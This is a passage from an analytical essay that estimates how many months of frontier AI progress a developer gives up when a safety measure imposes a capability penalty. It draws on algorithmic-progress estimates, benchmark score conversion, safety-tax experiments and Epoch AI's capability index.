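Ho's own best guess in 2026, counting every stage of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Other publications from 2026 mostly repeat earlier estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2- to 6-fold, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range from 3 to 60. Data on how much compute developers have used to train their models since 2024 would help, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the figures that AI companies could reasonably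 publish.

### Catching up is easier than leading

Scher specifies that he measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best model anyone can build with a given amount of compute. Catch-up can be much faster, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's outputs.

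Distillation shows the difference. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the larger model it learned from and needed 3 percent of the training compute. By Scher's measure, that is a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But the larger model had to exist first, and its developers couldn't have used distillation to get a 33-fold better model out of their original budget.

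Mertens and colleagues found the same split. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fairly low score on their benchmark fell 50-fold in about two years. At the top of the benchmark, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to compute and little to better methods. That share is probably too high. The compute behind their best models grew nearly 5,000-fold, whereas growth of 5-fold a year would give about 14-fold over the same period. Their starting point was well below the frontier, because their leading early model was Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI had already released GPT-4.

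The frontier's pace gives a rough check on whether algorithmic progress there could be 60-fold a year. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, that rate combined with 5-fold compute growth should have raised the frontier by about 0.96 units a year. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, or by 0.69 in the faster period after April 2024. A 16-fold rate predicts 0.74, which is close to the faster period. The 60-fold rate fits only with the slope from the Llama 3.1 family, which Ho and colleagues trust least.

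The frontier rate applies when a frontier developer wants to know how far behind a safety choice would put it. The catch-up rate applies when a developer with a fixed set of chips wants to know when it can reach a level others have already reached, as long as it is allowed to learn from their models. The table gives the first developer's lag and the second developer's wait for a penalty factor of 2. The lag assumes that training compute grows 5-fold a year, and the wait assumes that the developer's compute doesn't grow.

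| Yearly algorithmic progress | Who gives this rate | Lag behind the frontier, months | Wait with fixed chips, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-fold (none) | limiting case | 5.2 | no end |
| 2-fold | low end of Ho's range | 3.6 | 12.0 |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI, 2024 | 3.1 | 7.6 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess, 2026 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 16-fold | Scher, median | 1.9 | 3.0 |
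| 60-fold | Scher, weighted average | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The lags in the last two rows are included to test the formula. They are probably too short, because they are calculated with a catch-up rate where a frontier rate belongs.

Raising the estimate of algorithmic progress 20-fold, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, only halves the lag. Effective compute would grow 300-fold a year instead of 15-fold, but the formula divides by the logarithm of that number, which rises only from 2.7 to 5.7. Both figures also include the same growth in training compute, which narrows the difference further. With fixed chips, that growth is absent, and the wait falls from 7.6 months to 2.0.

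The ratio between the two lags is the same for any penalty, but the gap in months grows with the penalty. A penalty factor of 1.1 gives a lag of half a month or less at either rate, so a developer facing a small penalty can ignore the dispute. For a factor of 10, the lag is 10.2 months at the 3-fold rate and 4.8 months at the 60-fold rate, so it matters a lot to the developer which rate is right.

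### Gains that grow with scale

The 2024 estimate implies that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions responsible. They trained small Transformers and removed one modern component at a time, such as the optimiser or the method for tracking word order. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design, they improved it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

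Two safety penalty factors of 1.5 combine to 2.25 only if the changes behind them don't interact. If the losses overlap the way the gains in the last comparison did, the combined penalty is smaller.

Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain on small models, even with generous allowances for data and other improvements they hadn't tested. They found most of the remainder by training LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage, the earlier example of a penalty that grows with scale, was 7.9-fold at a weak level of performance and 29-fold at a stronger one. Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels.

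The effect of a second change also depends on scale. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind corrected the usual rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text (the "Chinchilla" result). The correction makes little difference for small models but more for large ones, reaching a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. The other changes counted contribute a combined factor of 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

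Invented numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose a new design needs 1.5 times less compute than the old one in a training run of 10^20 operations, and that this advantage doubles whenever compute grows tenfold:

| Operations in the training run | Advantage over the old design |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.5-fold |
| 10^21 | 3-fold |
| 10^22 | 6-fold |
| 10^23 | 12-fold |
| 10^24 | 24-fold |

A university group that always trains at 10^20 operations gains a one-time factor of 1.5 from the new design. If a frontier company's compute grows 5-fold a year, its advantage over the old design grows about 1.6-fold a year. Comparing the company's models with the old design will therefore show steady algorithmic progress, even though there have been no new algorithmic ideas since the first year.

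Gundlach and colleagues get almost the same number from real designs. Modern Transformers trained with ever more compute improve by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but don't improve relative to a plain Transformer, because the additions made since then are worth a constant factor of 2.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that people misread the usual figures and that Epoch AI's 8-month halving time is mostly a product of this effect. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, probably total less than 10-fold, or about 30 percent a year. This estimate also excludes better data, which he considers important.

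One of Byrnes's examples can be converted into months. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 now costs about 600 times less than it did in 2019. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. Only the methods and the data reduce the number of operations needed, together by 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. That rate gives a lag of 3.9 months for a doubled requirement.

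Byrnes also suspects double counting in a figure from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4-fold a year. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that the larger cluster reaches only 40 percent of its theoretical speed, down from 60 percent. If engineers bring it back to 60 percent, the company may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who estimates compute from the number of chips has already counted that gain. Multiplying the company's rate of algorithmic progress by the outsider's rate of compute growth then overstates total progress and makes the lag too short. Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model and is unsure what Amodei meant.

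The agreement among estimates near 3-fold can mislead in a similar way. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools the halving time for training compute with the yearly fall in the cost of running models, which is roughly 3-fold after allowing for cheaper hardware, because the two rates agree. Byrnes thinks running costs fell mainly because companies distil each new frontier model into small, cheap ones. If he is right, the rates measure two different processes that happen to have similar speeds, so their agreement is not evidence for either rate.

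Ho responded to much of this in his newsletter article two weeks later. He accepts that scaling up a few inventions may explain a large share of measured progress and that most existing estimates, including his own, were misleading as a result. But he doesn't accept that progress is slow. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 operations and extrapolated the results to about 10^23. They also left out the later stages of training, where much of the recent improvement has happened. And models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute had grown little, which scale-dependent methods can't explain. This is a good argument against the strongest version of Byrnes's view but weaker support for progress of 10-fold a year. Ho himself finds it hard to believe that methods improved a million-fold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, as that rate would imply.

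Better data could fill some of the gap. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the measured gains come from cleaner, more targeted and often synthetic training text, though he thinks new algorithms have contributed more since reinforcement learning started to work well. Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one published training recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

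Better text contributed a factor of 12 over the six years, and better recipes contributed a factor of 3.7. Their combined effect was a factor of only about 15, or 1.57 a year, far below the product of the two. This rate is the lowest of the recent estimates and the source of the 4.0-month lag. Patel and Han trained with at most 10^19 operations and didn't test artificial data or later-stage training, so their rate is best treated as a lower limit for the frontier. A safety rule that restricts training data would still deserve particular attention, because their evidence suggests that it affects the larger source of progress.

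### When the two growth rates can't be multiplied

Forecasters routinely multiply compute growth by algorithmic growth, and the 15-fold rate was calculated this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for algorithms, then rounds down to 10. This method is valid only if a better algorithm saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one.

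In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare the usual assumption with an extreme alternative. If T is training compute, A the quality of the algorithms and C the resulting capability, the usual assumption is

C = A × T

and the alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

In the second equation, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Once A exceeds T, capability is T × T, and further improvements in A have no effect until compute catches up.

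Suppose developers are in that situation and compute grows 5-fold in a year, so capability grows 25-fold. An analyst who believes the first equation will attribute a factor of 5 to compute and another to algorithms, and the standard formula will give a lag of 12 × ln 2 / ln 25 = 2.6 months for a doubled compute requirement. But a developer whose safety choice halves its useful compute ends up with a quarter of the capability. The frontier was at that level 5.2 months ago, when its compute was half as large, so the true lag is twice what the formula gives.

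Reality is probably somewhere in between. If, at the standard rates, half of the 3-fold algorithmic gain (on a logarithmic scale) comes only with larger training runs, halving compute also loses some of that gain. Effective compute then falls by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 2, and the lag is 4.1 months instead of 3.1. Scale dependence therefore has the opposite effect to the high catch-up rates, which shorten the lag.

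The calculation based on capability scores, which gave 2.5 months, partly avoids this problem. It uses the capability gained from extra compute within a single family of models, so it already includes any benefit that comes with size, at least for models that small.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were planning large runs. With flat budgets, they might have looked for and found methods that work well at a fixed size. So the past pattern doesn't prove that algorithmic progress must slow whenever compute growth does.

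### Penalties measured on small models

The penalty factor can depend on scale too, and researchers usually measure it on small models because a frontier training run costs too much to repeat. Suppose a change has a penalty factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 1.3 at 10^22. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the factor keeps growing at the same rate, it will be about 1.8 at that scale. At 15-fold yearly growth, a factor of 1.1 equals a lag of 0.4 months, 1.3 equals 1.2 months and 1.8 equals 2.6 months. Relying on only the smallest experiment would therefore underestimate the lag by a factor of six, a larger error than the dispute over algorithmic rates can produce.

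With the measurements reversed, the penalty shrinks as models grow. Extending that trend to 10^26 gives a factor of about 0.8, which would mean the safety change makes the frontier model better. A real penalty might well level off near 1 instead, and two measurements aren't enough to tell where.

Some evidence suggests a safety change that adjusts one component is more likely to have a stable penalty across model sizes than one that requires a different kind of network. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later improvements from a modern Transformer at once, the model became less efficient by about the same factor at every size they tried. The effect of changing the optimiser was also stable, but the effect of swapping the whole architecture varied with size. However, their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters.

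The capability penalty from filtering training data could shrink or grow with model size. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection of text matters most for small models, which have little room to store anything useless, and that large models can absorb nearly everything. On that view, giving up some high-quality text reduces a large model's capability less than a small one's. But strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model must be trained on the same text many times, which works worse than training it once on a bigger, less polished collection. A filter that barely reduces capability in a small experiment could therefore reduce it much more at the frontier.

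Extrapolation also magnifies measurement error. In the example of the growing penalty, suppose the factor at 10^22 operations could be anywhere from 1.25 to 1.35. At that scale, the uncertainty changes the lag by only about ten days. By 10^26, the factor could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.0 and the lag from 2.1 to 3.1 months, even if the trend holds over the four orders of magnitude that nobody has tested.

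## A ten-point drop on a benchmark

Researchers who test a safety change usually report a drop in benchmark score, such as from 90 percent to 80 percent, rather than a penalty factor. A ten-point drop can equal anything from under two months to more than a year of frontier progress, depending on the benchmark and the starting score.

People also use "a ten percent drop" to mean either a loss of ten percentage points or a relative loss of ten percent. The two are almost the same near the top of the scale, where a model that scores 90 percent would fall to 80 with the first and 81 with the second. But a model that scores 20 percent would fall to 10 with the first and only to 18 with the second.

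### The S-shaped score curve

Ho and colleagues built their capability scale on a simple assumption about scores. If a benchmark is much too hard for a model, the score is near zero, and if it is much too easy, the score is near 100 percent. In between, the score rises roughly in line with capability. They used a smooth S-shaped curve to describe this:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI compares them to the ratings of chess players and chess puzzles. A model should score 50 percent when C equals D. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1.

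The slope α depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, because a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. A range from easy to very hard makes the score climb slowly as capability grows, so α is small.

To get from a score back to capability, one works with odds. A score of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1 that an answer is right, and 90 percent means 9 to 1. For a score s, the logarithm of the odds equals the expression inside σ:

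ln(s/(1 − s)) = α(C − D)

When two models take the same benchmark, D is the same for both and cancels out:

change in log-odds = α × change in capability

Dividing the change in capability by S, the frontier's yearly gain, gives the time:

months = 12 × (change in log-odds) / (α × S)

Suppose the slope is 2 and the frontier gains 0.55 units a year, the average pace that Ho and colleagues found. The denominator is then 1.1.

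- From 50 to 40 percent, the log-odds fall by 0.405, which equals 4.4 months.
- From 90 to 80 percent, they fall by 0.811, which equals 8.8 months.
- From 95 to 85 percent, they fall by 1.210, which equals 13.2 months.

A ten-point drop is a bigger loss near the top of the scale because it multiplies the number of failures by more. A model that drops from 50 to 40 percent fails a fifth more questions. One that drops from 90 to 80 fails twice as many, and one that drops from 95 to 85 fails three times as many.

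The curve is symmetrical, so a fall from 20 percent to 10 is also equivalent to losing 8.8 months of progress. A relative loss of ten percent, from 20 to 18, is equivalent to only 1.4 months. A "ten percent" loss quoted without the two scores could mean either, so converting it to months can give an answer that is wrong by a factor of six.

### Slopes of real benchmarks

The slope of 2 is only an illustration. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives fitted slopes on the ECI scale for two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, those gains take two and a half years of frontier progress on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

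Published scores give a rough slope for a third benchmark, OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates an American school mathematics competition. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o with an ECI of 129.1 and 6 percent of the problems solved, and GPT-5 with an ECI of 150 and 87 percent solved. The log-odds rise by 4.65 over 20.9 ECI points, a slope of about 0.22 per point.

| Drop in score | Illustration (slope 2), months | WeirdML (0.08), months | ARC-AGI (0.21), months | OTIS Mock AIME (0.22), months |
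|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 40 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 90 to 80 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 95 to 85 | 13.2 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 |

The illustration nearly matches WeirdML because one unit on the original scale is about 24 ECI points, so a slope of 2 on that scale is about 0.08 on the ECI scale. The slope and the pace must use the same scale. Combining WeirdML's slope of 0.08 with the original-scale pace of 0.55 would give nine years instead of four months.

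The three columns for real benchmarks use the pace of 14 points a year. Epoch AI puts the pace of non-reasoning models at 6 points a year, and at that rate every figure in those columns would be 2.3 times as large.

A ten-point drop near the top converts to more months because the S-curve flattens there, but it's unclear from the data whether the S-curve is the right shape. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, and it predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-curve did. On a straight line, ten points equal the same number of months at any height. If the line were as steep as the middle of the S-curve, all three drops in the illustration would convert to 4.4 months, including the one from 95 to 85. A conversion from the middle of the scale is therefore much safer than one from near the top.

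### How long the frontier took to gain the same points

Dated benchmark scores offer a check on the formula. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has the most useful record, but its slope must be estimated first. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so a model that only guesses should score 25 percent. Epoch AI rescales such scores so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one.

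After rescaling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 54 percent becomes 39 and GPT-5's 85 percent becomes 80. The two models are 20 ECI points apart, which gives a slope of 0.092. A line fitted to eleven leading models from 2024 and 2025 gives 0.11. The calculations below use 0.1.

The table compares the formula's estimate with how long the best score in Epoch AI's records took to rise, and does the same for OTIS Mock AIME.

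| Benchmark and rise in best score | Period | Actual months | Months from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, 49 to 62 | May to September 2024 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, 62 to 77 | September to December 2024 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, 77 to 87 | December 2024 to July 2025 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| OTIS Mock AIME, 47 to 73 | September to December 2024 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| OTIS Mock AIME, 84 to 91 | April to August 2025 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

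The formula gives the right order of magnitude but is off by more than a factor of two in the row that covers the arrival of reasoning models. In the seven months between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December, the highest ECI score rose by 13.9 points, which would take nearly a year at the later trend. A formula that assumes steady progress can't reproduce a jump like this. The check is also a weak test of the slopes, because they come from many of the same scores.

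Scores on a single benchmark rise at uneven rates, even from similar starting points. On SimpleBench, a test of common-sense reasoning, the best score took more than six months to rise from 42 to 52 percent and then less than two and a half months to reach 62. When a ten-point drop is converted into months, the result is best read as an average over faster and slower periods.

### What breaks the conversion

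The correction for guessing matters a good deal for any multiple-choice test. With four options, a raw drop from 50 to 40 percent becomes a drop from 33 to 20 percent after the correction, and the log-odds fall by 0.69 instead of 0.41. A fall from 35 to 25 percent can't be converted, because 25 percent is chance, and a model slightly too weak for the test would get the same score as one that is hopelessly too weak.

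Mistakes in the answer key lower the highest score a model can reach. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 40 percent for the original version of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. A perfect model would therefore score about 60 percent. Epoch AI rescales for this too, which turns a raw drop from 50 to 40 percent into a drop from 83 to 67 percent. The conversion then gives more than twice as many months as it would from the raw scores.

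Scores near the top of a benchmark also measure capability less precisely. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that, on FrontierMath's hardest tier, a score of 50 percent corresponds to an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95 percent to 176, give or take 4. Those margins amount to a little under three weeks and about three and a half months of frontier progress.

The estimate assumes that scores scatter equally at every level, which the post describes as a poor assumption near the ends of the scale. In Epoch AI's own model, the scatter shrinks towards 0 and 100 percent. Under that model, the margin at 95 percent would be about 1.7 points, or six weeks, which is still more than twice as many weeks as in the middle of the scale.

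Test settings can change a benchmark score as much as a safety change does. Anthropic reported 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55 percent, give or take 3. It attributes the gap to differences in settings such as the prompt. At a slope of 0.1, those ten points convert to 4.6 months of frontier progress. Scores from before and after a safety change are comparable only if the same team produced both with identical settings.

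Formatting can also make a score misleading. Three older models scored between 13 and 15 percent on GPQA Diamond, well below chance, because they didn't write their answers in the form the scoring program required. Safety training that changes how a model phrases its final answer could lower its score in the same way, even if the model loses no scientific knowledge.

The conversion also assumes that one number describes a model's capability. This works fairly well for many benchmarks. The fit by Ho and colleagues explains an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding.

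A safety change could create the same kind of mismatch by damaging only one skill. If only the mathematics score falls, the formula gives the lag in mathematics, which overstates the general lag. To measure the general lag, a developer can test the model with and without the change on many benchmarks and place both versions on the ECI. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent after rescaling, which also excludes models for which almost every test is too easy or too hard.

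### Reasoning scores lost in safety training

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how training a finished reasoning model to refuse harmful requests affects its reasoning. The study used three models with 32 billion parameters each: s1.1, DeepSeek32B and LIMO. Other researchers had made all three by training the same ordinary language model to reason step by step.

Huang and colleagues then trained each model further on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, making five passes through the set. They did this with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, every answer contains the same short piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the answers contain long reasoning written by another model. Afterwards they tested all three models on science questions, and s1.1 on mathematics as well. They also counted how many harmful answers each model gave to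 1,000 harmful questions that weren't in the training data.

The table converts the science scores, which come from GPQA. The scores are all multiples of 1/198, and GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the slope of 0.1 should apply.

| Model and safety data | GPQA score, percent | Harmful answers, percent | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, DirectRefusal | 58.6 to 35.4 | 60.4 to 0.8 | 13.9 |
| s1.1, SafeChain | 58.6 to 51.5 | 60.4 to 30.8 | 3.4 |
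| DeepSeek32B, DirectRefusal | 55.6 to 40.4 | 50.7 to 6.3 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek32B, SafeChain | 55.6 to 54.6 | 50.7 to 42.1 | 0.5 |
| LIMO, DirectRefusal | 49.5 to 34.9 | 29.5 to 1.2 | 10.0 |
| LIMO, SafeChain | 49.5 to 41.4 | 29.5 to 30.5 | 4.7 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but severely lowered benchmark scores. The s1.1 and LIMO models ended up below the ordinary model they had started from, which scored 40.4 percent, so the safety training took away more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered scores less but also did less to reduce harmful answers. LIMO lost eight points with SafeChain and became no safer.

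The estimates in months for DirectRefusal are imprecise because the final scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. With 198 questions, chance alone moves a score of 35 percent by about 3.4 points in a typical run. A shift of that size in s1.1's final score could move its estimate from 13.9 months to as low as 11 or as high as 18.

Any one of the SafeChain losses is small enough that it could be due to chance. The standard error is about 3.5 points for a single run of 198 questions and about 5 points for the difference between two runs, so the seven-point loss for s1.1 is only 1.4 standard errors. But SafeChain lowered the score in all five comparisons that Huang and colleagues made, three on science and two on mathematics, so some loss is likely.

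A ten-point drop can be misleading, as it is on AIME24, a mathematics test with 30 questions. The s1.1 model fell from 40 to 30 percent after SafeChain training, or from 12 right answers to 9. If we use the OTIS Mock AIME slope as a stand-in, this drop equals 1.7 months, half the loss on GPQA. After DirectRefusal training the model got 4 answers right, a loss of 5.7 months compared with 13.9 on GPQA. The losses may be smaller on AIME24 because the training hurt the model's performance in science more than in mathematics, or because the borrowed slope is wrong.

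On the third test, MATH500, the s1.1 model fell from 91.6 percent to 87.4 with SafeChain and to 48.8 with DirectRefusal. Huang and colleagues also average the results over the three benchmarks, and this average fell by 7.1 points with SafeChain and 30.9 with DirectRefusal. An average like this can't go into the formula, because the benchmarks have different slopes and the model had a different starting score on each.

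### Whether better training would remove the loss

These losses may come from crude training that no frontier developer would use to prepare a model for release. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips, and the SafeChain training took fifteen. Both used only harmful questions, with no mathematics or science to keep the model's other skills in use.

The experiment partly supports the objection. DeepSeek32B lost only one point with SafeChain. The model that wrote the SafeChain answers is closely related to DeepSeek32B, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training on familiar-looking text does less harm. But the safety training also did little good in this case. The share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent, so the small drop in score may partly reflect how little the model changed.

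Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a more careful method in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The method gives a frozen copy of the model an extra instruction to behave safely. The original model writes an answer without that instruction, and training moves its probabilities at every token (a word or part of a word) towards those of the copy. The model therefore learns from its own text and changes mainly where its probabilities differ from the copy's.

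On 500 harmful prompts, the disagreement was largest in the first ten tokens of the answer, where a model starts to either refuse or comply, and dropped after about thirty. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token of a long answer equally, so it also changes text unrelated to that decision. Fu and colleagues think this is one reason it damages reasoning.

In five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, their method gave a better trade-off between safety and reasoning than two forms of ordinary fine-tuning. The largest improvement was 8.85 points, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The points measure safety and reasoning together, so they can't be converted into months. The result is good evidence that the training method affects the size of the loss, but the gains were largest on the smallest models, which are the least like a frontier model.

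*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim on this side, reporting better safety with no loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The method trains a model on safety and reasoning problems at the same time and compares the two updates at every step. If the safety update would move the model three units in a direction that doesn't affect reasoning and one unit in a direction that makes reasoning worse, the method removes the harmful unit and keeps the other three.

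This protects reasoning only to a first approximation, over small steps. It also weakens the safety training when the two goals conflict strongly. To limit that weakening, Sun and colleagues use only the reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety update, which may leave the skills most at risk unprotected.

Their definition of the safety tax is also more lenient than a penalty factor. It is the model's reasoning score before safety training minus its score afterwards, or zero if the score went up. But the method includes extra training on mathematics and code, which can offset a loss from safety training. Suppose a model starts at 60 percent, would have reached 65 with the extra reasoning training alone, and reaches 60 when safety training is added. The tax is zero by this definition, although the developer could have scored five points higher by using the same compute for reasoning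 training alone.

Other work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often impose heavy safety taxes, and attributes them to models learning to react to superficial features such as formatting or particular words. *EOPSA* (2026) also describes the tax as frequent and severe. It attributes the losses from fine-tuning to imitation of unfamiliar text, and those from reinforcement learning to rewards based only on the answer as a whole. Both papers propose a new method, however, and a heavy tax from existing methods strengthens the case for a new one.

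Researchers don't agree on what makes training crude, either. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, but in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the dataset with shorter reasoning did far more damage. The length of the examples probably matters less than whether they resemble the model's own reasoning and whether every one ends in a refusal.

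*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) takes the middle position that the methods it reviews reduce the loss but leave a slight one. This fits the evidence best. DirectRefusal's loss of 8 to 14 months results from its training recipe and is a poor guide to what a competent developer would lose. It is much harder to establish whether the remaining loss is zero or a few weeks, because a few weeks of progress changes the score very little.

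### Detecting a small loss from anti-scheming training

The capability penalty from training against scheming is closer to what a frontier developer would want to convert into months. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider written principles against covert behaviour before acting. This is very different from training a model on refusal examples, so the months lost in the *Safety Tax* experiment shouldn't be applied to it.

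An estimate of the lag in months is only as precise as the benchmark scores. Epoch AI measured o3 at 82 percent on GPQA Diamond. Around that score, one point equals about 0.6 months of progress. If a tester runs the model once before and once after the training, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.9 points. The score would have to fall by nearly eight points, or 4.3 months, before the tester could be reasonably sure that the loss was real. An unchanged score from a single run would therefore not rule out a lag of several months.

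Running each version 16 times, as Epoch AI does for most models on this benchmark, lowers the smallest loss a tester could reliably detect to a little over one month. Detecting a loss of half a month, the lag from a 10 percent increase in required training compute, would take about 90 runs of each version. These figures assume that every answer is an independent draw, which somewhat overstates the noise because both versions answer the same questions.

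Repeating one benchmark 90 times would still measure only one kind of skill. A developer could get similar precision by spreading the same number of answers over several benchmarks with scores in the middle of the range. That would also show whether the training had lowered general capability or only the ability to answer science questions.

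## The same model gap on different capability metrics

A developer that tests a model with and without a safety change usually gets several pairs of scores, and each pair can convert to a different number of months. Gaps between rival companies' models are useful for studying this because outside organisations have measured the same models in many ways. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, matched the best American models on one science benchmark but was about five months behind the trend on Epoch AI's index. On the hardest hacking tests, it never managed something the leaders did about half the time.

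### Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index

Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 on the ECI. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier passed that score around 10 February 2026, so the model was 5.1 months behind. The 90 percent interval for its score is 154.7 to 159.7. The trend line passed the lower figure in early December 2025 and the upper one in mid-April 2026, so the corresponding lag is between 3.1 and 7.3 months.

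The lag is 4.4 months when measured against released models, rather than 5.1 months against the trend line. The trend line gives a longer lag because on 16 July it stood at 163.4, almost a point above Claude Fable 5, the best model in the table at the time. But the trend line has the advantage of smoothing out chance variation in release dates.

Epoch AI uses two other rules to compare groups of models, and these give different answers again. One, for open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download), finds the last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the open one. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark scores many times and re-estimates the index each time. The open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the errors in the two models' scores are independent, Kimi K3 passes this test against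 GPT-5.4 Pro but not against GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out on 23 April, so its lag by this rule is 2.8 months.

For the gap between American and Chinese models, Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal. GPT-5.4 Pro was 1.2 points ahead of Kimi K3, so it narrowly counts as better, and the lag is 4.4 months. If the rule allowed 1.3 points, the lag would be 2.8 months here too, because GPT-5.4 Pro held the record for seven weeks. The frontier moves in steps, so a tiny change in a score or in the matching rule can change the lag by the full time between two records.

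### How Epoch AI fits the trend

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the 10 non-reasoning models that held the record when they came out, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fits another to 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The first line rises 6 points a year and the second rises 14. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

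The choice of trend line can determine whether a model appears behind or ahead of the frontier. The older line, if extended, doesn't reach 157.3 until July 2028, which would put Kimi K3 two years ahead. That mistake is easy to avoid now, but a forecaster in early 2024 had only the slower trend to use. They would have converted a ten-point loss into 20 months of progress, compared with 8.6 months at the later pace.

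The date of the change is also uncertain. In a separate analysis of the highest score over about four years, Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The uncertainty hardly affects the lag of a 2026 model, since 2026 is well inside the faster period in both analyses.

Epoch AI puts a 90 percent prediction interval around each line to show where it expects the next record-setting model to score. It builds the interval from 500 random redraws of the benchmark data. For each redraw, it re-estimates all the scores, refits the line and measures how far the record-setting models scatter around it. It then combines the 500 results, so the interval reflects both uncertainty about the line and the scatter of models around it.

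For 16 July 2026 the interval runs from 160.2 to 168.6, a width equal to seven months of progress. The interval contains Kimi K3's score for dates from early November 2025 to late April 2026, so a new frontier model with that score would have been unsurprising in that period. By that standard Kimi K3 was between 2.7 and 8.3 months late. This range measures something different from the range of 3.1 to 7.3 months above, which allows for error in Kimi K3's own score but takes the trend as exact.

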